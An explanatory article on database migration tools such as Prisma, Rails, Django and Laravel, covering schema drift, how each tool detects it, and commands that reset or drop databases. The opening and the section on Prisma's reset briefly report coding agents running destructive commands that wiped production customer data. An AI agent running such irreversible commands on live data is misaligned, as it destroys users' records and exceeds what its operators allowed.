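# Database migration tools that reset or overwrite a database when its schema has drifted

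## Schemas, migrations and schema drift

A database migration tool keeps the structure of a database consistent with the code of the application that uses it. Prisma and Drizzle do this for TypeScript applications, and the web frameworks Django (for Python) and Ruby on Rails (for Ruby) have migration tools built in. Their everyday commands change a live database one recorded step at a time. Other commands, meant for development, delete the database and rebuild it empty, or force its structure to match the code. Developers mostly use these when the database and the code no longer match. Coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run shell commands to complete a programming task, now run the same commands, sometimes on databases that hold real customers' data. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, attributes most of the data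 loss that agents have caused to a handful of commands that alter a database's structure.

A database's schema is its structure. It includes the tables, their columns, the type of each column (text, number, date), the indexes that speed up searches, and the constraints, which are rules such as "every customer must have an email address". It does not include the rows, which hold the data about each customer, so two shops with entirely different customers could use identical schemas.

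Code depends on the schema. If a developer adds a birthday field to a sign-up form, the database needs a birthday column before the new code can save anything. A migration is a file of ordered steps that takes the schema from one version to the next, in this case by adding that column. Developers rarely write migrations from scratch. They edit a description of the tables in the code, and the tool generates the migration from the changes. Django's *Migrations* describes a migration file as roughly equivalent to a commit in version control.

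### One schema, several databases

Migrations are useful because an application normally has more than one database. According to Real Python's *Django Migrations*, there is usually one for each developer, one for testing and one with live data. A development database typically sits on the developer's own machine and contains made-up customer records. Automated tests fill and empty the test database. The production database serves the real users. Many teams also have a staging database, a copy of production where they try out changes first. In Django, developers are meant to make each migration once, on a development machine, and then run the same file on colleagues' machines, on staging and eventually on production.

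The same migration file can still behave differently from one database to the next because the rows differ. A migration that adds a mandatory column with no default value works on an empty table but fails on a table with rows, because the database has no value to put in the new column for the existing rows. Prisma lists this among the ordinary causes of a failed migration.

Some tools provide separate commands for development and production databases. According to Prisma's *Development and production*, `migrate dev` is for development, while `migrate deploy` is for testing and production and does much less. But the connection string, which contains a database's address and credentials, determines which database a command acts on. Projects often keep this string in a variable named `DATABASE_URL`. If the variable holds the production address, a development command acts on the production database.

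### A shop with 10,000 customers

Take a small online shop with a single table, `customers`, on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system. Its code uses Prisma 7. Prisma (2026) made version 8 the default install in August and still supports version 7, whose migrations work much like those of older tools. The project has three migrations, each in a folder whose name begins with a timestamp:

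```sql
-- prisma/migrations/20260112090000_create_customers/migration.sql
CREATE TABLE "customers" (
    "id"    SERIAL PRIMARY KEY,
    "name"  VARCHAR(100) NOT NULL,
    "email" VARCHAR(255) NOT NULL
);

-- prisma/migrations/20260203143000_add_phone/migration.sql
ALTER TABLE "customers" ADD COLUMN "phone" VARCHAR(20);

-- prisma/migrations/20260316101500_add_birthday/migration.sql
ALTER TABLE "customers" ADD COLUMN "birthday" DATE;
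```

Running these files in order on an empty database produces a table with the columns `id`, `name`, `email`, `phone` and `birthday`. `VARCHAR(20)` means text of at most 20 characters.

The tool also needs to know which of the files a given database has already had, because running the first one twice would fail. So it keeps a list inside the database itself. In Prisma 7 this is a table named `_prisma_migrations`. The shop's production database has these rows in it, with the less interesting columns left out and invented checksums cut short:

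| migration_name | checksum | started_at | finished_at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20260112090000_create_customers | 8c1f… | 2026-01-14 08:00:02 | 2026-01-14 08:00:02 |
| 20260203143000_add_phone | 41d7… | 2026-02-05 08:00:03 | 2026-02-05 08:00:03 |
| 20260316101500_add_birthday | e09a… | 2026-03-18 08:00:02 | 2026-03-18 08:00:03 |

According to an account of Prisma's engine hosted by Mintlify, Prisma writes each row just before it runs the migration file and fills in `finished_at` only if the file succeeds. A row with neither a finish time nor a rollback time therefore marks a migration that failed partway. The checksum is computed from the file's contents, so it no longer matches if the file is later changed. Other tools record less. According to Ruby on Rails' *Active Record Migrations*, Rails inserts the version number from the file name into a table called `schema_migrations`. Drizzle ORM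 uses a table named `__drizzle_migrations`.

Prisma's *Migration histories* defines the migration history as the files and the table together. The table records which migrations ran. It does not describe the columns of `customers`, and someone can change those columns without updating it.

Prisma 7 applies migrations in the order of their names, whereas in Prisma 8 each migration records the schema version it starts from and the one it ends at. In Prisma 8, the database also stores a marker naming the schema version it is supposed to match and a ledger of every migration applied. Prisma's *The migration graph* cautions that reading the marker does not check the tables.

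The production database has 10,000 rows in `customers`. A database on a developer's laptop has the same five columns and the same three migrations in its history table, but its 20 customers are seed data, made-up rows that a script can reload at any time. Comparing the two databases' schemas and migration histories would show no difference.

### Three ordinary ways to drift

Schema drift is a difference between the live schema and the schema that the migration history would produce. It can happen without a serious mistake. Each case below starts from the tidy state above, and none changes the 10,000 customers' existing details.

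The shop's support staff want somewhere to keep delivery instructions, so a developer connects to production and runs `ALTER TABLE "customers" ADD COLUMN "notes" TEXT;`, meaning to write the migration later. The migration history lists five columns for `customers`, but the live table now has six, and within a month the new column contains notes for 400 customers. Prisma names its `db push` command as another cause of this kind of drift, because it changes the live schema to match the code without writing a migration file.

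The shop may run like this for a long time without trouble. If a colleague later writes a migration to add `notes`, it will work on every laptop but fail in production, where the column already exists. Django is especially prone to this problem because it generates new migrations by comparing the code with the migration files, without checking the database. According to Django's documentation, a developer who has edited the database by hand will "just get errors when migrations try to modify those tables".

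**A schema can drift when someone edits a migration file after it has run.** Suppose a developer notices that 20 characters is too short for a phone number with an extension, and changes `VARCHAR(20)` to `VARCHAR(30)` in the February file. The files now define `phone` as 30 characters, but the live column still holds 20, because the tool already has a row for that migration and will not run it again. Rails behaves the same way. The Rails guide recommends rolling the migration back before editing and rerunning it or, if other people already have the file, leaving it unchanged and writing a new migration.

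Prisma describes a nearly identical case, in which a developer changes a limit from 550 characters to 560 in a migration file that has already been applied, but not in the code's description of the table. When the developer resets the development database, Prisma replays the migrations and creates the column with a 560-character limit. It then generates another migration to change the limit back to 550. Development and production end up with the same schema, but every later deployment to production prints a warning that someone has modified an applied migration.

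**Switching to a branch that lacks an applied migration makes the project's files disagree with the database.** Developers keep code in git, a version control system, and work on separate branches, each with its own version of the project's files. Suppose a colleague began a redesign of the checkout page on a branch in February, before the `add_birthday` migration existed, and the shop's developer switches to that branch to help. Git removes the migration file and the birthday field from the code in the project folder, but it doesn't change the database. The files now describe four columns, while the live table has five and the history table has a row for a migration with no file. Nobody has done anything wrong, and switching back removes the discrepancy.

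In Rails, the migration status command prints `NO FILE` beside any migration that ran on a database but is no longer in the migrations folder. Rails keeps a snapshot of the whole schema in a file called `schema.rb`. Developers may delete old migrations deliberately because they can rebuild the database from that snapshot.

Prisma uses the term "schema drift" inconsistently. Its troubleshooting guide for version 7 uses the term only for changes made without a migration, and calls an edited or missing file a "migration history conflict". *Development and production* calls all of these drift. A migration history conflict can occur without any difference in schema, since correcting a typo in a comment changes a file's checksum but not the schema. The edited phone column and the missing birthday file are still drift, however, because the files would build a different table from the one that exists.

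The tools also differ on whether the migration files or the database is right when the two conflict. Prisma calls the migrations folder the "source of truth" for the history of the data model, while the Rails guide gives that role to the database. The `notes` column is an error in the database if the folder is the authority, but an omission from the files if the database is.

### What the files can bring back

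Suppose somebody drops every table in the production database. The three migration files are still in the project, and running them takes seconds. This recreates the `customers` table with all five columns and the right types, but without any of its rows.

The database's structure can be rebuilt from the files, except for anything they don't describe, such as the `notes` column. Old migrations can also stop working, for instance when they rely on application code that has since changed. This is one reason Ruby on Rails recommends building new databases from the snapshot.

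A seed script can restore the rows for the 20 invented customers on the laptop because their details are in a file, and a migration that inserts rows will insert them again when it is rerun. But the 10,000 real customers typed their details into a website, and the only copy was in the table. The shop can restore those rows only from a backup, and only as they were when it made the backup. An order placed an hour after the last backup is lost unless another system has a record of it.

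A migration can destroy data without dropping a table. If one migration drops the `phone` column and a later one adds it back, the final schema is unchanged but 10,000 phone numbers are gone. The PostgreSQL manual says of dropping a column, "Whatever data was in the column disappears." Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery* advises copying the data somewhere first. Undoing a migration can also destroy data, because reversing the addition of a column drops that column, and reversing the shop's first migration drops the whole `customers` table.

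Prisma 8 makes this distinction by labelling every operation in a migration. According to Prisma's *How migrations work*, "additive" operations add something new, "widening" operations change a structure without losing rows or values, "data" operations change only rows, and "destructive" operations, such as dropping a column, can lose rows or values. As the phone column shows, comparing the schemas before and after a whole sequence of steps would not be enough to label the sequence sensibly.

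### Four things a tool can do about drift

The mildest response to schema drift is to report it. Rails labels a migration `NO FILE` when its file is missing. In Prisma 8, `db verify` lists each difference between the tables and the code's description of them, without changing anything.

A tool can also help the developer repair the mismatch. The developer can remove the `notes` column by hand, or add it to the code and the migration history so that both match the database. For an edited or missing migration, Prisma recommends undoing the edit or restoring the file. These fixes change only the project files, not the database.

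The third possibility is to overwrite the live schema so that it matches the code, as a schema push does. A push would do nothing about the edited phone migration, because the code and the live column already agree on 20 characters. Once the developer accepted the data loss, it would remove the `notes` column, which is not in the code, along with its 400 delivery instructions. The same command would also remove every customer's birthday if it were run from the February branch.

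The tool can also start again from an empty database. A reset drops the database, or all its tables, and replays the migrations. This removes every kind of drift because nothing remains that could differ from the migration files. Prisma's *Limitations and known issues* states that resetting "results in data loss". On the laptop, the seed script then restores the 20 invented customers, and the developer loses about a minute. On production, the same steps produce the correct five-column table but replace the real customers with the 20 invented ones.

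## How the tools notice that history and live schema disagree

Migration tools differ a great deal in how thoroughly they check for schema drift. Rails compares two lists of version numbers. Prisma 7 builds a second database each time a developer runs `migrate dev`, the command that generates and applies migrations during development.

### Replaying the history in a shadow database

To detect drift, Prisma has to work out what schema the migration files would produce. The files may contain any SQL the database accepts, including handwritten statements, and Prisma's engine does not parse SQL. As Mintlify explains, the only way to learn what the files do is to run them. Running them on the development database could destroy its data, so Prisma runs them on a scratch database, which it calls the shadow database.

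Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes the procedure:

1. Prisma creates an empty shadow database or, if the project's settings name an existing one, wipes that.
2. It replays the migration history there, one file after another.
3. It introspects the result, meaning that it asks the shadow database which tables, columns, types and indexes it now has.
4. It compares that schema with the schema of the development database.
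5. If the two differ, it lists the differences and stops. If they match, it goes on to generate a new migration from any changes in the code.

Suppose the shop's developer adds the `notes` column by hand to the laptop database as well as to production. The three migration files produce a `customers` table with five columns in the shadow database, but the table on the laptop has six. `migrate dev` then prints something like this, with some explanatory lines left out:

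```text
Drift detected: Your database schema is not in sync with your migration history.

[...]

[*] Changed the `customers` table
  [+] Added column `notes`
```

*Upgrade from 6.0.1 -> 6.5.0 broke migrate dev* (Vincent, 2025) includes a complete message of this kind. According to the message, the list shows the changes that lead from the expected schema to the actual one. A plus sign therefore marks something in the database that the migration files do not create, and a minus sign marks something they create that the database lacks. Below the list, Prisma proposes a reset.

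The replay takes time because a project with 200 migrations has to run all 200 to find one stray column. Prisma noted in a 2025 change to its engine, *feat(perf): ORM-623 add cache for migration data*, that a single `migrate dev` could rebuild the schema from the migrations up to three times. Caching the first result cut a run against a remote database from about two minutes to one.

The comparison can also miss changes. Migrations can create triggers (procedures the database runs automatically when rows change) and other features that Prisma's engine does not fully recognize. If someone deletes a trigger by hand, the list of differences may omit the deletion. Mintlify gives this as a reason for the reset, saying that only replaying the migration files on an empty database guarantees that everything in them is present.

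A more practical limit is that `migrate dev` inspects only the database in the connection string. If the developer had added `notes` to production alone, running the command on the laptop would find no drift. Deploying wouldn't reveal the column either unless a migration touched it, because Prisma's `migrate deploy` never compares schemas. According to Mintlify, Prisma left the comparison out because it needs a shadow database, which many teams do not want in a production pipeline, and because a deployment command should not block deployments.

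A developer can still check production deliberately with `migrate diff`, which compares any two schemas. An option makes it return exit code 2 when they differ, so a scheduled script can send an alert. Some people run `migrate dev` against production instead. In a May 2025 forum post, *Drift detected*, a user of Prisma 6.5 described a production database for which Prisma listed almost every table as new. The database recorded more migrations than the user's project folder contained. If the missing files had created those tables, replaying the rest would have produced a nearly empty schema, which would explain why Prisma listed the tables as new.

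### Checksums for edited and deleted files

Comparing schemas cannot reveal every edit to a migration file. Suppose one of the shop's migrations also filled a table with the countries the shop ships to, and a developer later added Norway to that file. The edit would not change the schema, but a newly built database would contain Norway and the existing ones would not.

Prisma catches such edits with the checksum in the `_prisma_migrations` table. The checksum is a SHA-256 hash of the migration file, so even one extra space changes it. On each run of `migrate dev`, Prisma hashes the current file and compares the result with the stored hash. Echobind's *Make Prisma Ignore a Migration Change* shows how to calculate the hash by hand with `shasum -a 256`. Deleted files are simpler to find because the table has a row for a migration that has no file in the folder.

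In the shop, the edited phone migration no longer produces the stored checksum, which begins with `41d7`, and Prisma prints:

```text
- The migration `20260203143000_add_phone` was modified after it was applied.
```

The message gives the file's name but not what changed, because the old text can't be recovered from a hash. The developer has to check git to find out whether the edit affected a column or only a comment. In this case, the replay would also show the difference in the column's length.

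The February branch, where the `add_birthday` file is absent, fails both tests as well.

Prisma's `migrate deploy` warns about edited migration files but applies the pending migrations anyway. According to Prisma's documentation, it does not warn about missing migration files.

### What other tools compare

Rails checks only version numbers. Its `db:migrate` command reads them from the migration file names and runs any migration whose number isn't already listed in `schema_migrations`. Rails stores no checksum, so it doesn't detect that the phone migration was edited, and it doesn't inspect the `customers` table before running migrations.

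Rails does inspect the database afterwards, for a different purpose. Its `db:migrate` command finishes by rewriting `schema.rb`, the snapshot of the whole schema, from the live database. If the laptop has a hand-made `notes` column, a line for it appears in the snapshot the next time the developer runs any migration. An attentive developer will spot the line in git. If nobody does, the project's official snapshot will include a column that no migration creates. Every new database built from the snapshot will then have the column, unlike one built by replaying the migrations from the beginning. New Rails projects turn this rewriting off in production, so the shop's production column would not surface this way.

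**Django checks the order of applied migrations.** Each migration lists the migrations it depends on, and Django records the name of every applied migration and the time it ran. Before applying anything, the `migrate` command checks whether any applied migration depends on one that has not been applied. If one does, the command stops with an `InconsistentMigrationHistory` error.

This often happens when a project replaces Django's built-in user accounts with its own after going live. The migration for Django's admin pages ran long ago, but it now depends on one that has never run, which creates the new accounts table. That order is impossible, so stopping is correct. None of the shop's three problems involves the order of migrations, so Django's check would miss all three.

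**Flyway validates checksums without replaying migrations.** Flyway is a migration tool used mostly in Java projects, and like Prisma 7, it runs plain SQL files. By default, it compares the files' names and checksums with those in its history table each time it migrates. A mismatch stops the run, whereas `migrate deploy` in Prisma only prints a warning. The edit to the phone migration would therefore stop Flyway, but Flyway would not detect the `notes` column because validation does not check the tables.

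Flyway also reports applied migrations whose files have disappeared. By default, it ignores a missing migration that is newer than every remaining file, a setting meant for databases that a later version of the application has already used. This exception applies to the shop's February branch.

Drizzle's `push` command reads the live database's schema, compares it with the tables described in the code, and works out the SQL that would remove the differences, all without using migration history. It detects the `notes` column because that column isn't in the code, but it can't detect an edited or missing migration file because it never opens the migrations folder.

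**Prisma 8 compares hashes of the schema's description.** A marker in the database identifies the schema version by a hash of the code's description of the tables. The `db update` command changes the database without a migration, so it may leave the marker with a hash that matches no migration's end state. If that happens, `db migrate` stops before changing anything. Prisma still labels this version a release candidate, and it does not yet offer a trial run in a shadow database.

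A hand-run `ALTER TABLE` doesn't change the marker, so `db migrate` still runs, but each operation in a migration has its own checks. According to Prisma, the tool first tests whether the change is already present and skips the operation if it is. Otherwise, it tests that the database is in the state the operation expects, makes the change, and tests again. If a colleague at the shop later writes a migration that adds `notes`, Prisma 8 would therefore skip the step in production, whereas Prisma 7 would fail.

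The test for an added column checks only whether a column of that name exists. If the support staff's version had the wrong type, Prisma 8 would still skip the operation. It would catch the error at the end of the run, when it compares the whole database with the code's description before updating the marker. That comparison checks for missing or different items, so an extra column that the code doesn't describe does not stop the run. A developer can find extra columns by running `db verify --strict`.

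The table applies each test to the shop's three cases, on a database where all of them have occurred.

| Command | What it compares | `notes` column added by hand | Phone migration edited | Branch without the birthday migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma 7 `migrate dev` | Replayed files with live schema; checksums | Found | Found | Found |
| Prisma 7 `migrate deploy` | Checksums | Not found | Warning only | Not found |
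| Prisma 8 `db verify --strict` | Code with marker and live schema | Found | Not found | Found, because the marker differs |
| Rails `db:migrate:status` | Version numbers | Not found | Not found | Found |
| Django `migrate` | Order of applied migrations | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Flyway `validate` | Names and checksums | Not found | Found | Not found by default |
| Drizzle `push` | Code with live schema | Found | Not found | Sees an extra column, not a missing file |

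Of these tools, Prisma 7 has the most thorough test for drift, but it runs only in the development command. This test is also the most likely to interrupt a developer, sometimes without good reason.

### Alarms that repeat or mislead

Some differences reappear on every run. Vincent's development database used `pg_cron`, a PostgreSQL extension that runs scheduled jobs inside the database, and `migrate dev` listed it as an unexpected addition each time. The standard fix is to activate the extension in a migration file. Prisma's *Native database functions* warns against activating extensions any other way, because the shadow database needs the same ones.

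That advice cannot work here on a single server, because PostgreSQL allows `pg_cron` in only one database per server. When Vincent put the extension in a migration, the replay failed because it ran in the shadow database, which was a different one. Leaving the extension out caused drift, and Vincent had been getting past the drift warning by typing "y" to accept the reset. That stopped working when version 6.5.0 replaced the prompt with an error.

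A separate shadow database does not always solve the problem. Somacortoi, in *Shadow database issues with extensions* (2025), set one up for a project that used `pg_cron` and `pg_partman`, an extension that splits large tables into smaller ones. Both extensions keep tables in their own areas of the database, which Prisma's wipe did not clear. The next run failed because the migrations tried to insert rows that were left over from the previous run.

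In other cases the difference is real but harmless. A developer commenting on Prisma's *Preview feature feedback* had installed `pgtap`, a set of testing tools, on a local database and deliberately left it off the deployed one. Prisma tried to reset the local database at every migration, so the developer asked for a way to mark an extension as optional or for development only. Prisma did for a time let projects declare extensions in the code's description of the database. According to its *PostgreSQL extensions*, Prisma deprecated that feature in version 6.16.0 and now recommends migration files again.

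Checksums also produce misleading alarms. Windows and Linux end lines of text with different characters, and git can convert between them when it saves or retrieves a file. Lightrun's *The migration `20210501202953_name_of_previous_migration` was modified after it was applied*, a copy of a 2021 issue from Prisma's GitHub page, traces the message in its title to that conversion. A user found that committing a migration on Windows, deleting it and checking it out again changed every line ending, although nobody had edited the SQL, and concluded that this had changed the checksum. Atlas' *Checksum Mismatch between Different Environments* describes the same problem in Atlas, another migration tool. Flyway avoids it by calculating its checksum line by line and leaving out the line endings.

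Users cannot always find the cause. ClauWeb69 (2024) reported that Prisma 5.14 prompted for a reset of a local MySQL database on every run, with no changes in between, and listed missing foreign keys (rules that tie rows in one table to rows in another) in ten tables. In *Migration Modified After Applied (but checksums are the same)* (2025), jermahs found that the stored checksums of two old migrations matched those of the files, but still got the message that the migrations had been modified.

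Some false alarms have obscure causes. In a 2021 case that Lightrun also copied, Prisma reported drift on every run because the project's first migration included a statement creating `_prisma_migrations`, Prisma's own history table. Deleting the statement fixed the problem. All these posts come from people who had run into trouble, so they show what kinds of false alarm occur but provide little evidence of how common they are.

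Prisma's drift warning may be least helpful the first time Prisma Migrate runs on a healthy existing database. There are no migration files to replay, so the shadow database stays empty and every table in the real one counts as drift. Lightrun's *Drift detected after prisma migration dev and wants to reset the database?* copies a question from someone who had moved a working database from Prisma 1 to Prisma 2. Queries ran fine, but `migrate dev` reported that it needed to reset the database. The user asked how to make Prisma keep the schema already in the database.

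In February 2022, in a thread on Lightrun, a Prisma maintainer gave commands that write the existing structure into a first migration and mark it as applied without running it. This is called baselining. If Flyway finds tables but no history table, it stops and suggests a baseline.

### Which side is right

Prisma treats the schema from the files as the expected one, so it reports the `notes` column as added to the database rather than missing from the files. This is a choice of wording, and the comparison itself is symmetrical. Prisma reads the structure and not the rows, so it would print the same line whether `notes` held 400 delivery instructions or nothing. The line would also be the same whether support staff relied on the column every day or a developer had created it as an experiment and forgotten it.

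Prisma's documentation differs from Rails's on whether the migration files or the database is the "source of truth". Prisma's *Understanding Migrations* uses the term for something else, the description of the tables in the code.

When two of the migration files, the code and the live schema match, the third is sometimes the one to correct. If a developer adds a field to the code and runs `db push`, the code and the database match and only the files are behind, so the likely answer is to write the missing migration. But on the February branch the files and the code match, so the same rule would change the database, although the shop still wants its birthday column.

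The right fix in these cases depends on what the developer intended, and none of the three records that. According to Prisma's version 8 documentation, developers should decide for themselves whether to keep or undo a change made by hand. In Prisma 7, `migrate dev` proposes a reset in every case, which is right only if the files are correct and nobody needs the rows.

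## Commands that drop and rebuild the database

Of the migration tools covered here, only Prisma has offered to reset a database when it detects schema drift. Until March 2025 it did this with a yes-or-no prompt, and since then it has suggested the reset command in an error message. Rails, Django, the PHP framework Laravel and the database host Supabase provide resets as separate commands, which a developer has to know about and type. A few Java and .NET tools have, or used to have, settings that drop tables automatically.

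### Prisma's prompt and the error that replaced it

When the shop's developer runs `migrate dev` in Prisma 6.4 on the laptop database with the hand-made `notes` column, Prisma prints this below the list of differences:

```text
? We need to reset the "public" schema at "localhost:5432"
Do you want to continue? All data will be lost. › (y/N)
```

PostgreSQL also uses "schema" to mean a named area that holds tables inside a database. The default one is `public`. "Namespace" is a less confusing term.

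The capital N marks "no" as the default, so pressing Enter ends the command without changing the database. If the developer types "y", Prisma drops the namespace and all its tables, replays the three migrations, and continues with the original command.

Prisma's reset prompt is worded clearly enough, but it interrupts another task, and the developer can only continue by accepting. Lightrun's *`npx prisma migrate dev --create-only` actually resets database* copies a report from a developer who had used the `--create-only` option, which writes a migration file without applying it. Prisma found two tables that the migrations had not created and prompted the developer to reset a PostgreSQL database at an Amazon address. The developer accepted, then wrote that it was surprising for a command that should only create a file to modify the database.

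A user in 2021 lost a local table the same way, as described in Lightrun's *`migrate dev --create-only` with empty schema but existing database schema detects drift*. The project's code defined no tables yet, but the database had one. The user accepted the reset, and the database ended up empty because the project had no migrations to replay.

Prisma (2025) announced on March 13 that `migrate dev` would no longer reset databases, starting with version 6.5.0. Prisma wrote in the release notes that the prompt had defaulted to "no" but that "having this prompt in the first place was a mistake". In the same situation, the shop's developer would now get an error instead of a question. `migrate dev` still prints the line about needing to reset `public`, followed by a suggestion to run `prisma migrate reset` and a warning that this deletes all the data, and then stops. In the case Vincent reported,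 it returned exit code 130, which command-line programs normally return after someone presses Ctrl+C.

The developer now has to run a second command to wipe the database, so a stray "y" can no longer do it. But the message lists only one remedy, which destroys every row. It leaves out the options of dropping the `notes` column by hand or writing a migration for it.

The suggested command, `migrate reset`, also did not help Vincent, whose drift came from the `pg_cron` extension. After a reset, the next `migrate dev` detected `pg_cron` again and stopped.

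According to Madden, older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever they could not handle the database's state, and people followed the suggestion because they trusted the tool to keep the process safe. Madden was promoting Prisma 8, which has no reset command, but the messages above support this account of the older versions.

Prisma versions up to 6.4.1 show the reset prompt, while later 6.x versions and Prisma 7 print the error. Some of Prisma's documentation still describes the old prompt. The version 7 page *Limitations and known issues* says that Prisma Migrate "sometimes prompts you to reset the database". The version 7 troubleshooting guide and a copy of Prisma's instructions for coding agents on mcpservers.org also say that the command will ask.

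### What `prisma migrate reset` does

According to Prisma's version 7 reference page, the command recommended in the error message drops the database or namespace, creates a new one with the same name, and applies every migration from the beginning.

How much a reset drops depends on the database system. According to Prisma's *Development and production*, it removes the whole database on MySQL, the namespace on PostgreSQL and SQL Server, and the database file on SQLite. If the shop's blog kept its articles in the same PostgreSQL namespace as the customers, resetting the shop would delete the articles too, and the shop's migrations would not recreate their table. Articles in a separate namespace would survive. The reset also removes any permissions an administrator had granted on the old namespace, so another program that reads the shop's tables may still lack access after Prisma rebuilds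 them.

The reset also drops the `_prisma_migrations` table because it is in the same namespace. Prisma fills in a new one as it replays the files, with new dates and checksums. This clears the warning about the edited phone migration, because the column now has the 30-character length set in the edited file and the stored checksum matches that file. But the table no longer shows when the shop first applied each migration.

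Prisma deletes the data before it replays the migrations. If an old migration no longer works, the command stops and leaves the developer with no data and only part of the schema.

Some hosting providers don't let an ordinary account drop and create databases or namespaces. Prisma then does what its documentation calls a soft reset, which keeps the database or namespace but deletes its contents, including all the rows. An error message posted by DylanTonic in *Can I customize `reset` behaviour to allow Migrate to with with Aurora DSQL?* appears to come from this fallback, which the engine's code calls `best_effort_reset`. Aurora DSQL, an Amazon database service, does not allow several structural changes in one transaction (a group of changes that succeed or fail together). The fallback needed several, so it failed, and Prisma reported that it "could not clean up the database entirely".

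Prisma's documentation is inconsistent about whether a reset restores seed data. *Limitations and known issues* says that a reset runs the project's seed script. According to a note on the command's reference page, version 7 stopped doing this, and Prisma's instructions for agents also list seeding as a separate step in version 7. The note is probably right, since it describes a specific change. The shop's developer would therefore have an empty `customers` table until they ran `prisma db seed`, which puts the 20 invented customers back.

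Prisma's `migrate reset` asks for confirmation unless the developer adds `--force`. Recent versions also block the forced command when it is run by a coding agent they recognize, until a person consents. Yet Prisma's MCP server, a program that lets AI models call Prisma's functions as tools, includes a `migrate-reset` tool that runs `prisma migrate reset --force`. The list of tools places it beside `migrate-status`, which only reads. The `--force-reset` option of the `db push` command also empties the database but rebuilds it from the code instead of the migrations.

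Prisma 8 has no equivalent command. Madden writes that to empty a database through Prisma 8, a developer would first have to remove the table definitions from the code, where a code reviewer would see the change. Developers can still drop the database with PostgreSQL's own tools or use the old command in Prisma 7, which Prisma distributes as `prisma@prev`.

### Rails: three commands and two sources

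Rails can rebuild a database from either the migration files or `schema.rb`, its snapshot of the whole schema. According to the Ruby on Rails guide, `db:reset` drops and recreates the database, loads the snapshot and then loads the seed data. `db:migrate:reset` drops the database and replays every migration, but doesn't load seed data.

If the shop used Rails, `db:reset` and `db:migrate:reset` could produce different tables. For example, the developer might have edited the phone migration from 20 characters to 30 after running it, and the snapshot might include the hand-made `notes` column. `db:reset` would then create a 20-character phone column and a `notes` column, because the snapshot came from the live database, while `db:migrate:reset` would create a 30-character phone column and no `notes` column. The Rails guide warns that replaying migrations can itself cause schema drift if someone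 has altered, reordered or removed them.

This difference isn't obvious from the names. Write Software Well's *All the Database Tasks in Rails* says that `db:reset` runs the migrations, which contradicts the current guide.

The third command, `db:schema:load`, sounds harmless. It runs `schema.rb`, which for the shop would contain something like this:

```ruby
create_table "customers", force: :cascade do |t|
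  t.string "name", limit: 100, null: false
  t.string "email", limit: 255, null: false
  t.string "phone", limit: 20
  t.date "birthday"
end
```

According to Ruby on Rails' *SchemaStatements#create_table*, the `force` option drops a table before creating it, and `force: :cascade` also drops objects that depend on the table, such as a view (a saved query). Rails writes the option into the snapshot for every table, so loading the snapshot into a database with 10,000 customer records deletes them and leaves an empty customers table. Tables that aren't in the snapshot keep their rows.

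The same thing happens with `db:setup`, which creates the database, loads the snapshot and adds seed data. As Write Software Well notes, the command doesn't drop an existing database first, but loading the snapshot still drops the tables inside it. The guide recommends `db:prepare` as a command developers can safely run more than once, because it doesn't reload the snapshot when the tables already exist.

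None of these Rails commands prompts for confirmation. In the Rails source code, `db:drop` checks whether the database is marked as production and, if not, drops it. By default, it drops both the development and test databases. If `DATABASE_URL` is set, it uses the address in that variable instead.

Rails added the production check after developers had run these commands on production databases by mistake. BigBinary's *Rails 5 prevents destructive action on production database* describes developers who did this with `db:schema:load` while debugging. Some customers of the hosting company Heroku had downloaded their production settings to their own machines to investigate a problem. These mistakes happened often enough that Richard Schneeman, who worked at Heroku, set out to prevent them.

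Rails also has a command that empties tables without dropping them. `db:seed:replant` deletes the rows and then loads the seed data.

### Django: deleting the rows but keeping the tables

Django's built-in `flush` command is closer to `db:seed:replant` than to a reset. It deletes the rows from the application's tables but keeps the tables, so it does nothing about schema drift. If the shop used Django and somebody ran `flush` on production, it would delete all 10,000 customer records but leave the empty `notes` column in place.

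The command also leaves Django's record of applied migrations untouched, which is a problem when a migration has inserted rows. If the shop's list of shipping countries came from a migration, `flush` deletes the countries, and running `migrate` again does not restore them because Django still has that migration recorded as applied. According to the built-in help in Django's *flush.py*, the command removes data added during migrations and "does not achieve a 'fresh install' state".

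One developer, Pradeek, proposed clearing the migration records as well, so that Django would run the data-loading migrations again. Tim Graham, a Django maintainer, replied that the tables would still exist, so developers would have to mark all the structural migrations as applied without running them. Graham thought it was easier to drop the database and start over, and he wrote a change to Django's documentation recommending this. Years later, Zlatanovski asked in *Exclude option for the "flush" django-admin command* for a way to exclude tables that migrations had filled, and Django's maintainers declined.

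Django's `flush` command prompts for confirmation before it runs. An old version of the prompt included the database's name and a warning that the command would "IRREVERSIBLY DESTROY" all the data in it. The `--noinput` option skips the prompt, according to its help text.

Django itself has no command that drops a whole database. Many projects get one from django-extensions, a popular add-on package, whose `reset_db` command drops the database and creates an empty one. The developer then has to run `migrate` to create the tables, which also restores any rows that the migrations insert. `reset_db` asks for confirmation unless it is run with `--noinput`.

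`reset_db` has an option to close other programs' connections before dropping a PostgreSQL database, because PostgreSQL normally can't drop a database while anything else is connected to it. This restriction gives busy production databases some accidental protection, because `reset_db` without the option, or `db:reset` in Rails, may fail while customers are using the shop. The restriction doesn't apply to commands that drop the tables inside a database, such as Prisma's reset on PostgreSQL or `db:schema:load`.

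### Laravel and Supabase

Laravel's `migrate:fresh` drops every table in the database and runs all the migrations. Adding `--seed` also loads the seed data. An older command, `migrate:refresh`, undoes the migrations one by one before running them again, so each migration needs working code to reverse it. `migrate:fresh` doesn't need that code because it drops all the tables regardless of the migration history.

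`migrate:fresh` drops every table in the database, whichever application it belongs to. Some teams share one database between several applications and use prefixes to separate their tables, such as `shop_customers` and `blog_articles`. Running `migrate:fresh` for the shop would drop the blog's tables too.

Laravel asks for confirmation only if the application's environment is set to `production`. On a developer's machine, where the environment is normally `local`, the command runs without asking. The `--force` option skips the confirmation in production.

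Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and provides a command-line tool that runs a copy of its system on the developer's machine. By default, `supabase db reset` recreates only the local database, then applies the project's migrations and loads the sample rows in `seed.sql`. It does this without a confirmation prompt.

Adding `--linked` to this routine local command makes it reset the hosted project that the folder is connected to, which can erase the shop's customer records. Supabase's tool can't recreate a hosted database the way it recreates a local one, so it runs a script that drops everything users have created there, then applies the migrations. The `--db-url` option does the same to any database whose connection string the developer supplies. Here the tool prompts for confirmation first, with "no" as the default, but the general `--yes` option answers "yes" automatically.

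### Settings that drop tables automatically

With some tools, a developer chooses a setting once, and the application or migration tool then drops the tables without a reset command whenever the setting's condition is met.

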